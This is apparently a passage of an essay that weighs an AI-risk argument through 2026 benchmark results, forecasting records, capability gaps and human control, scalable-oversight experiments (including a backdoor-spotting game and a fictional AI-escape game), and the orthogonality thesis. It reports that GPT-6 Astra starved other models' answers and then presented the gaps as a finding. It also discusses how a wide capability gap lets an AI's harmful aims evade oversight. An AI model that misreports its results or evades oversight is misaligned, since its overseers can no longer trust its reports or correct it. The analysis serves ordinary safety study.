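An invariant subspace of an operator is a closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, that the operator maps into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every linear operator that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor has one in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, the kind physicists use in quantum mechanics. One of Anthropic's internal models found an operator that has none, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

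On this problem, the model outdid the whole mathematical profession, which is a higher standard than outdoing any single expert. But famous successes are a biased sample. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems, but according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, it had given its model about 4,000. OpenAI therefore reported no progress on roughly nine-tenths of them. Mathematicians had not solved those either, so the failures don't show that the model is worse than people, but they do show that it can't yet solve open problems reliably.

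### Unfamiliar games

General intelligence includes competence at unfamiliar tasks, and mathematics is familiar to a model that has read most of what the world has written on it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests this competence with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, partly by writing down the rules of each game in a logical shorthand it invented as it played. This result uses the lowest of the three standards, but on a kind of task where people had long seemed to have a clear advantage.

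The model's score also depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the game. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model selected, and 99.9 per cent with another that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The second setup is arguably fairer, since human players can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But the 37-point gap makes it hard to say what the model can do apart from its harness.

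### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do entire freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the company Scale AI. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. Each project includes the instructions, any input files, and the work that a paid professional delivered. An AI agent receives the instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Epoch AI explains in a review of such benchmarks that human raters then compare the output with the freelancer's work in a web viewer. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the raters judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

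When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Scale AI calculated that Manus had earned $1,720, or less than $300 per successful project. The average project was worth $600, so Manus succeeded mostly on the cheaper jobs. Of the failed submissions, 45.6 per cent were too poor in quality for a client to accept, and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing files or empty folders.

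In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent (38 projects). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent (99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. The summer results used stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, so the increase did not come from better models alone.

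The standard here is a working professional in each trade, who is well above a typical person but usually below the best expert. Ana, who has an ordinary education, could not design a building or animate a video without training, so she would probably score far below 41.3 per cent. A skilled human would not score 100 per cent either, because if a second, equally good freelancer did all 240 projects, raters would sometimes prefer the first one's work. The score for human parity is therefore below 100 per cent, though it's unclear how far below.

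### Research work

Epoch AI has also tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the models against the rubrics it would apply to an employee, where 100 per cent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

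Some of the mistakes were strange for such capable systems. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but put so much into one chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

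The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious handicap when they have to check their own work. Models are also worse than experts at judging research proposals. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee.

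The result "none on any task" is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are dropped once models pass them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail. Models also lack an employee's knowledge of the house style and the organisation's past work, as a talented outsider would. Still, someone has to find and fix the errors in a report that is 82 per cent right, and finding them may take almost as long as writing the report.

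### How fast this has changed

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

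| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
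| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He also blames two more general mistakes. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall partway back to its older, slower trend. And he had not fully appreciated that when scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so low early scores can hide rapid progress.

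Todd agrees that most of the forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now. A review by Epoch AI of forecasts for 2025 is also more favourable to them. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. They missed badly only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 points too low. The run of underestimates weakens the common complaint that premise 1 is a product of hype, since people who discounted the hype made the larger errors. It does not prove that progress will continue, and the diminishing returns Thorstad describes could still set in.

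### Whether this is already general intelligence

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that it does. They reason that we regard people as generally intelligent because they are reasonably competent across many areas, such as language, mathematics and practical reasoning, even though everyone makes mistakes and no one is good at everything. We judge this competence by what people say and do, without inspecting their brains. Chen and colleagues argue that language models now provide the same kind of evidence, and that anyone who rejects it is holding machines to a standard that many humans would fail. They cite a Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per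 cent of the time.

In reply to objections, they also argue that although models need far more text than a child does to learn a language, how someone acquired an ability is a separate question from whether they have it. They don't think intelligence requires a body either.

Their standard is the typical person, and plenty of intelligent adults would also fail at Epoch's work on their first day, so Epoch's results don't refute them. A better objection is that most of those adults would improve. An employee whose chart is heavily corrected will probably draw a better one next month. A model can keep notes, but its weights stay the same until its developers train it again. If general intelligence is largely the ability to pick up new skills, which is how Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure their alternative to AGI, then testing only what a model can do today leaves out much of it. ARC-AGI-3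 is some evidence that models can learn quickly within a task, but its games are much shorter than a job.

Another objection is that a good average can hide serious gaps. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues gives the example of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, which scored about 57 per cent on tests of ten mental abilities, but about 24 per cent under a scoring method that penalises uneven results. Averages also depend on what goes into them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The benchmark, GDPx, leaves out industries such as government and real estate because its designers want to track the fields where frontier models will matter most. That makes it useful for choosing a model to buy, but a poor test of whether AI is better than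 people in general. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was similarly uneven. It set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). People's abilities are uneven too, but in a familiar way. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why "general intelligence" is a useful idea for humans. An employer who learns that someone has proved a famous theorem can safely assume that this person would notice if a fifth of their data were blank, but the same assumption about an AI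 system could be badly wrong.

"General" can therefore mean that a system will attempt almost any mental task, that it does well on average, or that it has no serious weaknesses. The leading models of late 2026 will attempt almost any mental task, but they still have serious weaknesses, and whether they do well on average depends on the tasks and the standard of comparison. Premise 1 says that AI will exceed human intelligence in general, which sounds like the third sense, but AI might be dangerous even if it has some serious weaknesses. A system can fail at a task that needs many abilities because it is weak in one of them, as happened in GPT-6 Astra's experiment. A task that mostly needs one ability, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, depends far less on the system's other abilities, like designing a clear chart.

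## How an intelligence gap affects human control

Premise 2 is that people could not reliably control an AI that exceeded human intelligence in general. Turing was already worried about this in 1951. He thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In another passage, he allowed that we might keep the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though we would still feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

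It isn't obvious why a machine's intelligence should threaten human control if people can switch the machine off. The usual explanation concerns the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between an AI system and whoever supervises it.

### What a wider gap does

Suppose Ana owns a chain of shops and hires Ben, who understands money far better than she does, to run its finances. After a month, Ben can predict which figures Ana will look at, while she has little idea what he will do next. He can also find options she has never considered, so any list of forbidden actions she gives him will cover only the ones she has thought of. And he produces work she cannot judge, so when he tells her a complicated lease will save money, she has to take his word for it.

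If Ben were only slightly better than Ana with money, she could follow his reasoning once he explained it. If he is far better, she can't judge his explanation either. Ana can still dismiss Ben at any time, just as Turing's operators could cut the power, but this protects her only if she can tell when to do it. Dismissing him also does more harm once nobody else knows how to run the finances.

Good recognised this problem in his proviso that the ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the proviso. An article in Gizmodo criticises the many writers who leave it out.

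The proviso requires more than obedience, because Good assumed that people would need the machine's advice on how to control it. The machine would therefore have to be docile before people had a reliable way to control it, and people would have to tell good advice from bad, which the intelligence gap makes difficult. Ana would be in the same position if she asked Ben how to audit him. She could test his answer by showing it to another accountant or trying it in one shop first. But if Ben is dishonest, asking him for advice will not make him honest. Similarly, the machine's docility would have to come from how people built it.

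### The comparison with gorillas

The best-known comparison is Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem." In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on human decisions about their forests, which they can't influence and don't know about.

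Most people who destroy gorilla habitat have nothing against gorillas. They want farmland, timber or minerals, and the gorillas happen to live there. A large intelligence gap can therefore be disastrous for the weaker party even when the stronger one isn't hostile. It can also turn out well, as it has for mountain gorillas, whose numbers have grown since the 1980s because people chose to protect them. But the gorillas had no control over that choice or the earlier destruction.

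The comparison has an obvious weakness, because gorillas did not design humans. AI developers choose what a system learns, reward it for being helpful, and test it before release. They can also run the same system through thousands of situations, examine its internal workings to some extent, and go back to an earlier version if they dislike the new one. Russell's own proposal depends on this control over design. He wants people to design machines that remain uncertain about what humans want and therefore have a reason to defer to them.

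The gorillas show what can happen to a species when another is far more intelligent, but they are poor evidence that the same will happen to us. How much humans gain from being the designers depends on how precisely developers can shape a system's motives. Developers reward behaviour without seeing the reasons behind it, just as a driving examiner cannot tell a careful driver from one who is careful only to get a licence. They also have to use their advantage before it is too late, because a system would be harder to correct if it resisted having its values changed.

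### Intelligence and power

In the gorilla comparison, intelligence is the source of human power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that much of the writing about superintelligence confuses power with intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before agriculture, but better knowledge and technology let them change the planet's climate. On this view, we should worry about how much power AI systems get, which we can limit with familiar measures such as restricting their access and monitoring what they do.

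A brilliant medical program that can only print recommendations has less power than a mediocre one that controls a hospital's drug pumps. A system can therefore be very intelligent without having much power. But as the first program's recommendations improve, making patients wait for a doctor's signature will harm more of them, and the hospital will be more tempted to connect the program to the pumps. An intelligent system might also gain power by persuading people or by anticipating what they will do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people with good tools at persuasion or at forecasting world events. If they are wrong, it will be harder to keep intelligent systems from gaining power.

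In a related objection, Grace argues that humans came to dominate other animals by cooperating and passing on knowledge for thousands of years, not because each human could outwit each gorilla. A person raised without that knowledge would struggle to survive in a gorilla's forest. An AI more intelligent than any individual human would therefore not necessarily be a match for humanity. It would face governments, companies and armies, many of them with AI of their own. Grace adds that power also comes from money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness, and that a new AI system might have none of these.

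This is a good objection to any story in which one clever machine outwits everyone. It's less reassuring about machines in general, because they would not start from nothing. Pretraining gives a model much of the written knowledge people accumulated over thousands of years, and a developer can run many copies of the model, which might cooperate more closely than people do. They would still lack property, legal rights and a reputation, at least until people gave them some.

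Institutions also direct people who are more capable than their managers. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the physicists under him included Nobel Prize winners. Groves could not have checked their calculations. He controlled the money and access to sites and documents, and relied on the physicists to check each other's work. Hospital managers similarly supervise surgeons without being able to perform surgery themselves.

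However, these people are more capable than their managers only in their own fields, and by far less than a superintelligence would be. They also have salaries to lose, and most of them want roughly what the institution wants. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was an exception. He passed designs for the bomb to the Soviet Union and did not confess until 1950. Checking his calculations more closely would not have exposed him, because his physics was excellent. Fuchs was a problem for Groves because their motives differed, regardless of which of them was more intelligent.

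### The gap and the motive

A capability gap is dangerous only if the more capable party has different goals or makes mistakes that nobody notices. A navigation app has far more information about the roads than any driver, but drivers don't struggle to control it because it has no goals of its own. Its mistakes can still be dangerous. Some drivers have followed their apps into lakes, though they discovered the error immediately.

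A wider gap can make the more capable party's bad motives harder to detect, even though it doesn't make those motives worse. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a harmful aim, and its supervisors would notice such an aim nine times out of ten. The chance of an undetected harmful aim is then 1 per cent. If the gap grew until they would notice only one time in ten, that chance would rise to 9 per cent, even though the chance of a harmful aim would still be 10 per cent. Premises 2 and 4 are therefore more worrying together than either is alone.

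An AI's mistakes can go unnoticed even if its goals match ours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines what might happen as AI does more of the research that produces new AI. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight that research needs and how much it gets. The oversight gap need not grow with the capability gap. More capable systems might make fewer errors than human researchers and so need less supervision. They leave extensive logs, and developers can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. They could also free researchers from routine work, giving them more time to supervise.

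But AI could widen the oversight gap too. An automated researcher can produce code and experiments faster than people can review them, and its results may rely on mathematics that nobody on the staff understands. A company that needs fewer researchers will have fewer people to do the reviewing, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. Even a company that could supervise its systems properly may decide that doing so costs too much. Chan and colleagues propose measuring these effects, for example by recording how researchers spend their time and by going back over past work to count the errors reviewers missed. They do not try to estimate which effects will outweigh the others.

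### Checking can be easier than producing

A supervisor doesn't always need to be as able as the person doing the work, because some answers are easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can check the answer, 83 and 97, in under a minute. The check works just as well if the answer came from a dishonest person or a superintelligence. Similarly, a visitor who couldn't have found the way across an unfamiliar city can still recognise the airport.

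Mathematicians now have a way to check proofs like this. Someone who reads a proof on paper may need years of training and can still miss an error, and nobody has time to verify every result their own work depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", which the programming language Lean helps relieve. People or AI systems can write out a proof in full in Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

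A proof assistant's kernel would never find an interesting proof itself, but it can reject an invalid one even from a model that outperforms every living mathematician. The model's motives don't matter either, because a proof written to deceive has to pass the same test as any other.

OpenAI used this method for some of the results it released in October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

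Somebody still has to check that the code proves the intended theorem. Xena gives an example of short Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The code refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful but reject any attempted proof. A more dangerous mistake would be a statement that was true and provable but was not the one people cared about. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not suggested otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code"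 could easily have assumed that the code proved more.

The more ambitious a theorem is, the harder it can be to check its statement. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Understanding what the code proves requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the writer's computer ran out of memory trying to check it, until Anthropic lent them a much larger machine. They ran the code in isolation from the rest of their files, because unfamiliar code can in theory delete files. Lean has also had a bug in its kernel.

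A proof checker therefore leaves people with a much smaller job than reading the proof. They still have to decide what they want proved, and recognise it when it is written in code. The same limitation would apply if an AI wrote software and proved that it met a specification. If the specification did not mention privacy, the proof would not show that the software protected anyone's privacy.

### Judgement without a checker

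A program can't check most work the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. No program can determine whether a company should expand abroad, or whether a line of research is worth two years of someone's time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make judgements of this kind. The team used a model to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. The models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

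The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs; guessing would give 50 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77 per cent. (A more common measure of agreement gives 83 per cent, but covers only 50 of the pairs.) Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

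These results don't show that AI has bad judgement in general. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and suspected that Fable 5 had also thought very little before answering. The benchmark also treats the researchers' opinions as the correct answers, so a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, and nobody could tell from its score that it was right. That is unlikely to explain scores near chance, but it would become a serious problem if models overtook the experts. Even among the experts, estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before the discussions and the filtering.

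Models do much better at research when they can use experimental results to check whether they are on the right track. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human expert's attempts. It was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. Choosing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, so the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. But we should expect this pattern if training improves models most at tasks that somebody can score.

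This difference affects which work people can safely hand over. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the forum writer frmsaul argues that we can delegate a task with an easily verified numerical result even to an AI we don't trust. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some important questions are hard to express as a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more intelligent models. Anthropic researchers who built automated safety researchers make a similar distinction, citing an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that such systems can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement lets errors through. People could therefore have good control over a much more capable system in some kinds of work but lose control of the same system in others.

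### Measuring oversight across a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a capability gap matters. They had language models play games in which one model acts as an overseer and another tries to defeat it, and then rated the models with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of G and its opponent has a rating of H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is:

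p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and p is one half. An overseer 200 points behind should win about 24 per cent of the time. At 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, so p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At 800 points behind, p is about 1 per cent.

These are ratings for skill at one game, and a generally able model may not be equally good at every game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. They then modelled how general ability, *g*, translates into skill at a particular game:

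- Below some level g₁, a player is too weak for extra ability to help. A toddler who is bright for their age still loses every game of chess.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the player's rating in the game rises by α points for every extra point of general ability.
- Above g₂, the player has mastered the game, and more ability makes no difference.

The first test was a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Anyone who knows this and goes first will beat even a superintelligence every time. As expected, the models' ratings levelled off once the models had found the perfect strategy.

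The slope α can differ between the overseer and its opponent. As both sides improve, oversight gets easier if extra ability helps the overseer more, and harder if it helps the opponent more. Engels and colleagues found both patterns across four games that were more realistic. The last column of the table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability, which is enough to win about 91 per cent of votes on Chatbot Arena.

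| Game | The overseer's task | Does ability help the overseer? | Does it help the opponent? | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Yes | No | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | Yes | Yes, but less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Slightly | Yes, much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | Yes | Hardly | 9.4% |

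The judge in Debate has only two answers to choose from and would be right half the time by guessing, so a success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely better than having no oversight. In the other three games, an overseer who acted at random would almost never win, so their lower success rates may reflect more skill.

The estimates also assume that the overseer can get help. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that the two sides would be evenly matched if they had equal general ability, and that each point of ability adds one point of skill. Supervising across a 400-point gap in one step then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24 per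 cent of the time, but both succeed only about 6 per cent of the time, so the extra step lowers the overall chance of success.

If the game favours the overseer, extra steps can help. Suppose the overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Across a 400-point gap, it would still be 200 points ahead and would win 76 per cent of the time. If the gap were split into two equal steps, the overseer would be 400 points ahead at each, and would win 91 per cent of the time at each step and 83 per cent overall. Designers of oversight methods would therefore benefit from choosing tasks on which the overseer has a natural advantage.

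Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages in the table from lines fitted to the models' ratings, using the best number of steps for each game, rather than measuring them in games played at a 400-point gap. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents in the experiment won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10.0 per cent therefore seems to depend on extending the lines to opponents stronger than any tested. It also assumes that neither side's skill levels off, although skill did level off in the counting game.

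The games are much simpler than real supervision, too. The models acted as adversaries because they were instructed to, and pretending to escape from a fictional company is very different from escaping from a real one. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans, whereas real attacks can be spread over many files. Chatbot Arena scores reflect what people like as well as how able a model is. The models dated from early 2025 or before and were far less capable than today's. So we can't use these experiments to estimate the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence. But they give some evidence that the effect of a gap depends on the task, and that a method that works across a small gap may fail across a larger one.

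People would also have to supervise a real system many times. Engels and colleagues point out that if each occasion carries a probability *p* of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control after *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to one half after 69 occasions if *p* is 1 per cent, and after about 69,000 if *p* is one in 100,000. For comparison, they cite a US safety requirement for aircraft of fewer than one death per 100,000 hours.

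That calculation depends heavily on the word "permanently". LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, two of the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues analysed, disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects a contest in which each new danger leads to a countermeasure. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as intelligent as the systems trying to manipulate them, and these assistants would block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extraordinarily complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug, and people would get no second chance if it failed. A 1 per cent failure rate would be far too high if Yampolskiy is right, but if LeCun is right it would be a serious nuisance that people could learn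 from.

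## Whether intelligence determines goals

If people could lose control of a machine more intelligent than they are, it matters a great deal what the machine would want. Some philosophers think that enough intelligence would determine what it wants, because a mind that understood everything would also understand what is worth wanting. Premise 3 depends on the opposing view, the orthogonality thesis, which is that intelligence alone does not determine a mind's goals.

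### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom writes that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." He means that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals. On this view, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. A much less intelligent agent could have the same goal, and another superintelligence could be devoted to human welfare.

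Bostrom's restatement of the thesis contains the phrase "more or less" twice, because some combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals. Even if it could store a description of a goal, it would only have that goal if it affected the system's decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself. None of these exceptions rules out a superintelligence with a harmful goal.

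Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Ana's belief that the airport road is clear will only get her to the airport if she wants to go there. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about what is good and still have no desire to do it. On Hume's view, facts can still change what we want. A reader's comment on Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* gives the example of someone who wants a glass of gin, learns that the glass contains gasoline, and no longer wants to drink it. But the only desire that changed was the instrumental one to drink from that glass, and the person still wants gin.

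Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could be true without it:

- Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have another desire strong enough to override them.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it.
- A machine might work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs and desires, yet still steer the world very effectively towards some outcome.

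Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give a thought experiment that makes the thesis easier to accept. A powerful machine that cares only about the number of paperclips is about to turn your body into paperclips, but first lets you argue for your life. Unless you can point out a mistake in its arithmetic, the only argument that could change its decision is that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips. The thought experiment puts the burden on critics to say what other argument would work, but it doesn't prove the thesis, because it assumes that a machine so good at reasoning could care only about paperclips.

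### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Bostrom also considers an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, unless they will happen on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. For example, he would rather have dental work on Tuesday without anaesthetic than on Monday with an anaesthetic injection that stings a little.

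Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be intelligent. Something is wrong only with what he wants, and he can be excellent at getting it. He might correctly predict how much the drilling will hurt and find the cheapest dentist in town. He might even foresee that he will try to cancel when he wakes up on Tuesday, and pay a large deposit to stop himself.

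Philosophers disagree about whether even indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Sharon Street has argued that a man with this indifference seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail. In her version, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, so he has little reason to dread it. Richard Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this man is avoiding suffering, like the rest of us, and merely happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. To test for real indifference, Chappell offers the man a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. The Tuesday option includes brainwashing him to think it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. A man who still chooses Tuesday seems as irrational as he did before Street added her details.

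The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on who is right about rationality, because it concerns only intelligence in the instrumental sense, which is narrower than what philosophers may mean by "rationality". Bostrom chose the narrower concept because predicting what a machine will do requires knowing how well it can pursue its goals, and a machine with irrational goals could still be very powerful. The thesis therefore leaves open whether a superintelligence would have other mental abilities that affect its goals.

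### Armstrong's narrower version

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, defended it at length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or that the agent would need twenty years to look up. His version of the thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He does not claim to prove this for machines that people could build. For those, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

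**Agents that could exist in theory.** Computer scientists have described an ideal agent called AIXI, which would be at least about as good as any other agent at earning rewards. The rewards can be for anything, so AIXI could pursue any goal that someone can measure. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines using something like AIXI to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue a goal such as counting sand. If the design works, an intelligent sand-counting machine is physically possible, even though its designer isn't.

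To deny this, a critic would have to make the implausible claim that there are some goals no possible designer could build a machine to pursue efficiently. If counting sand were such a goal, a human society that spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build an efficient sand-counting machine would be bound to fail. The society would also be unable to count sand efficiently itself, however much it wanted to.

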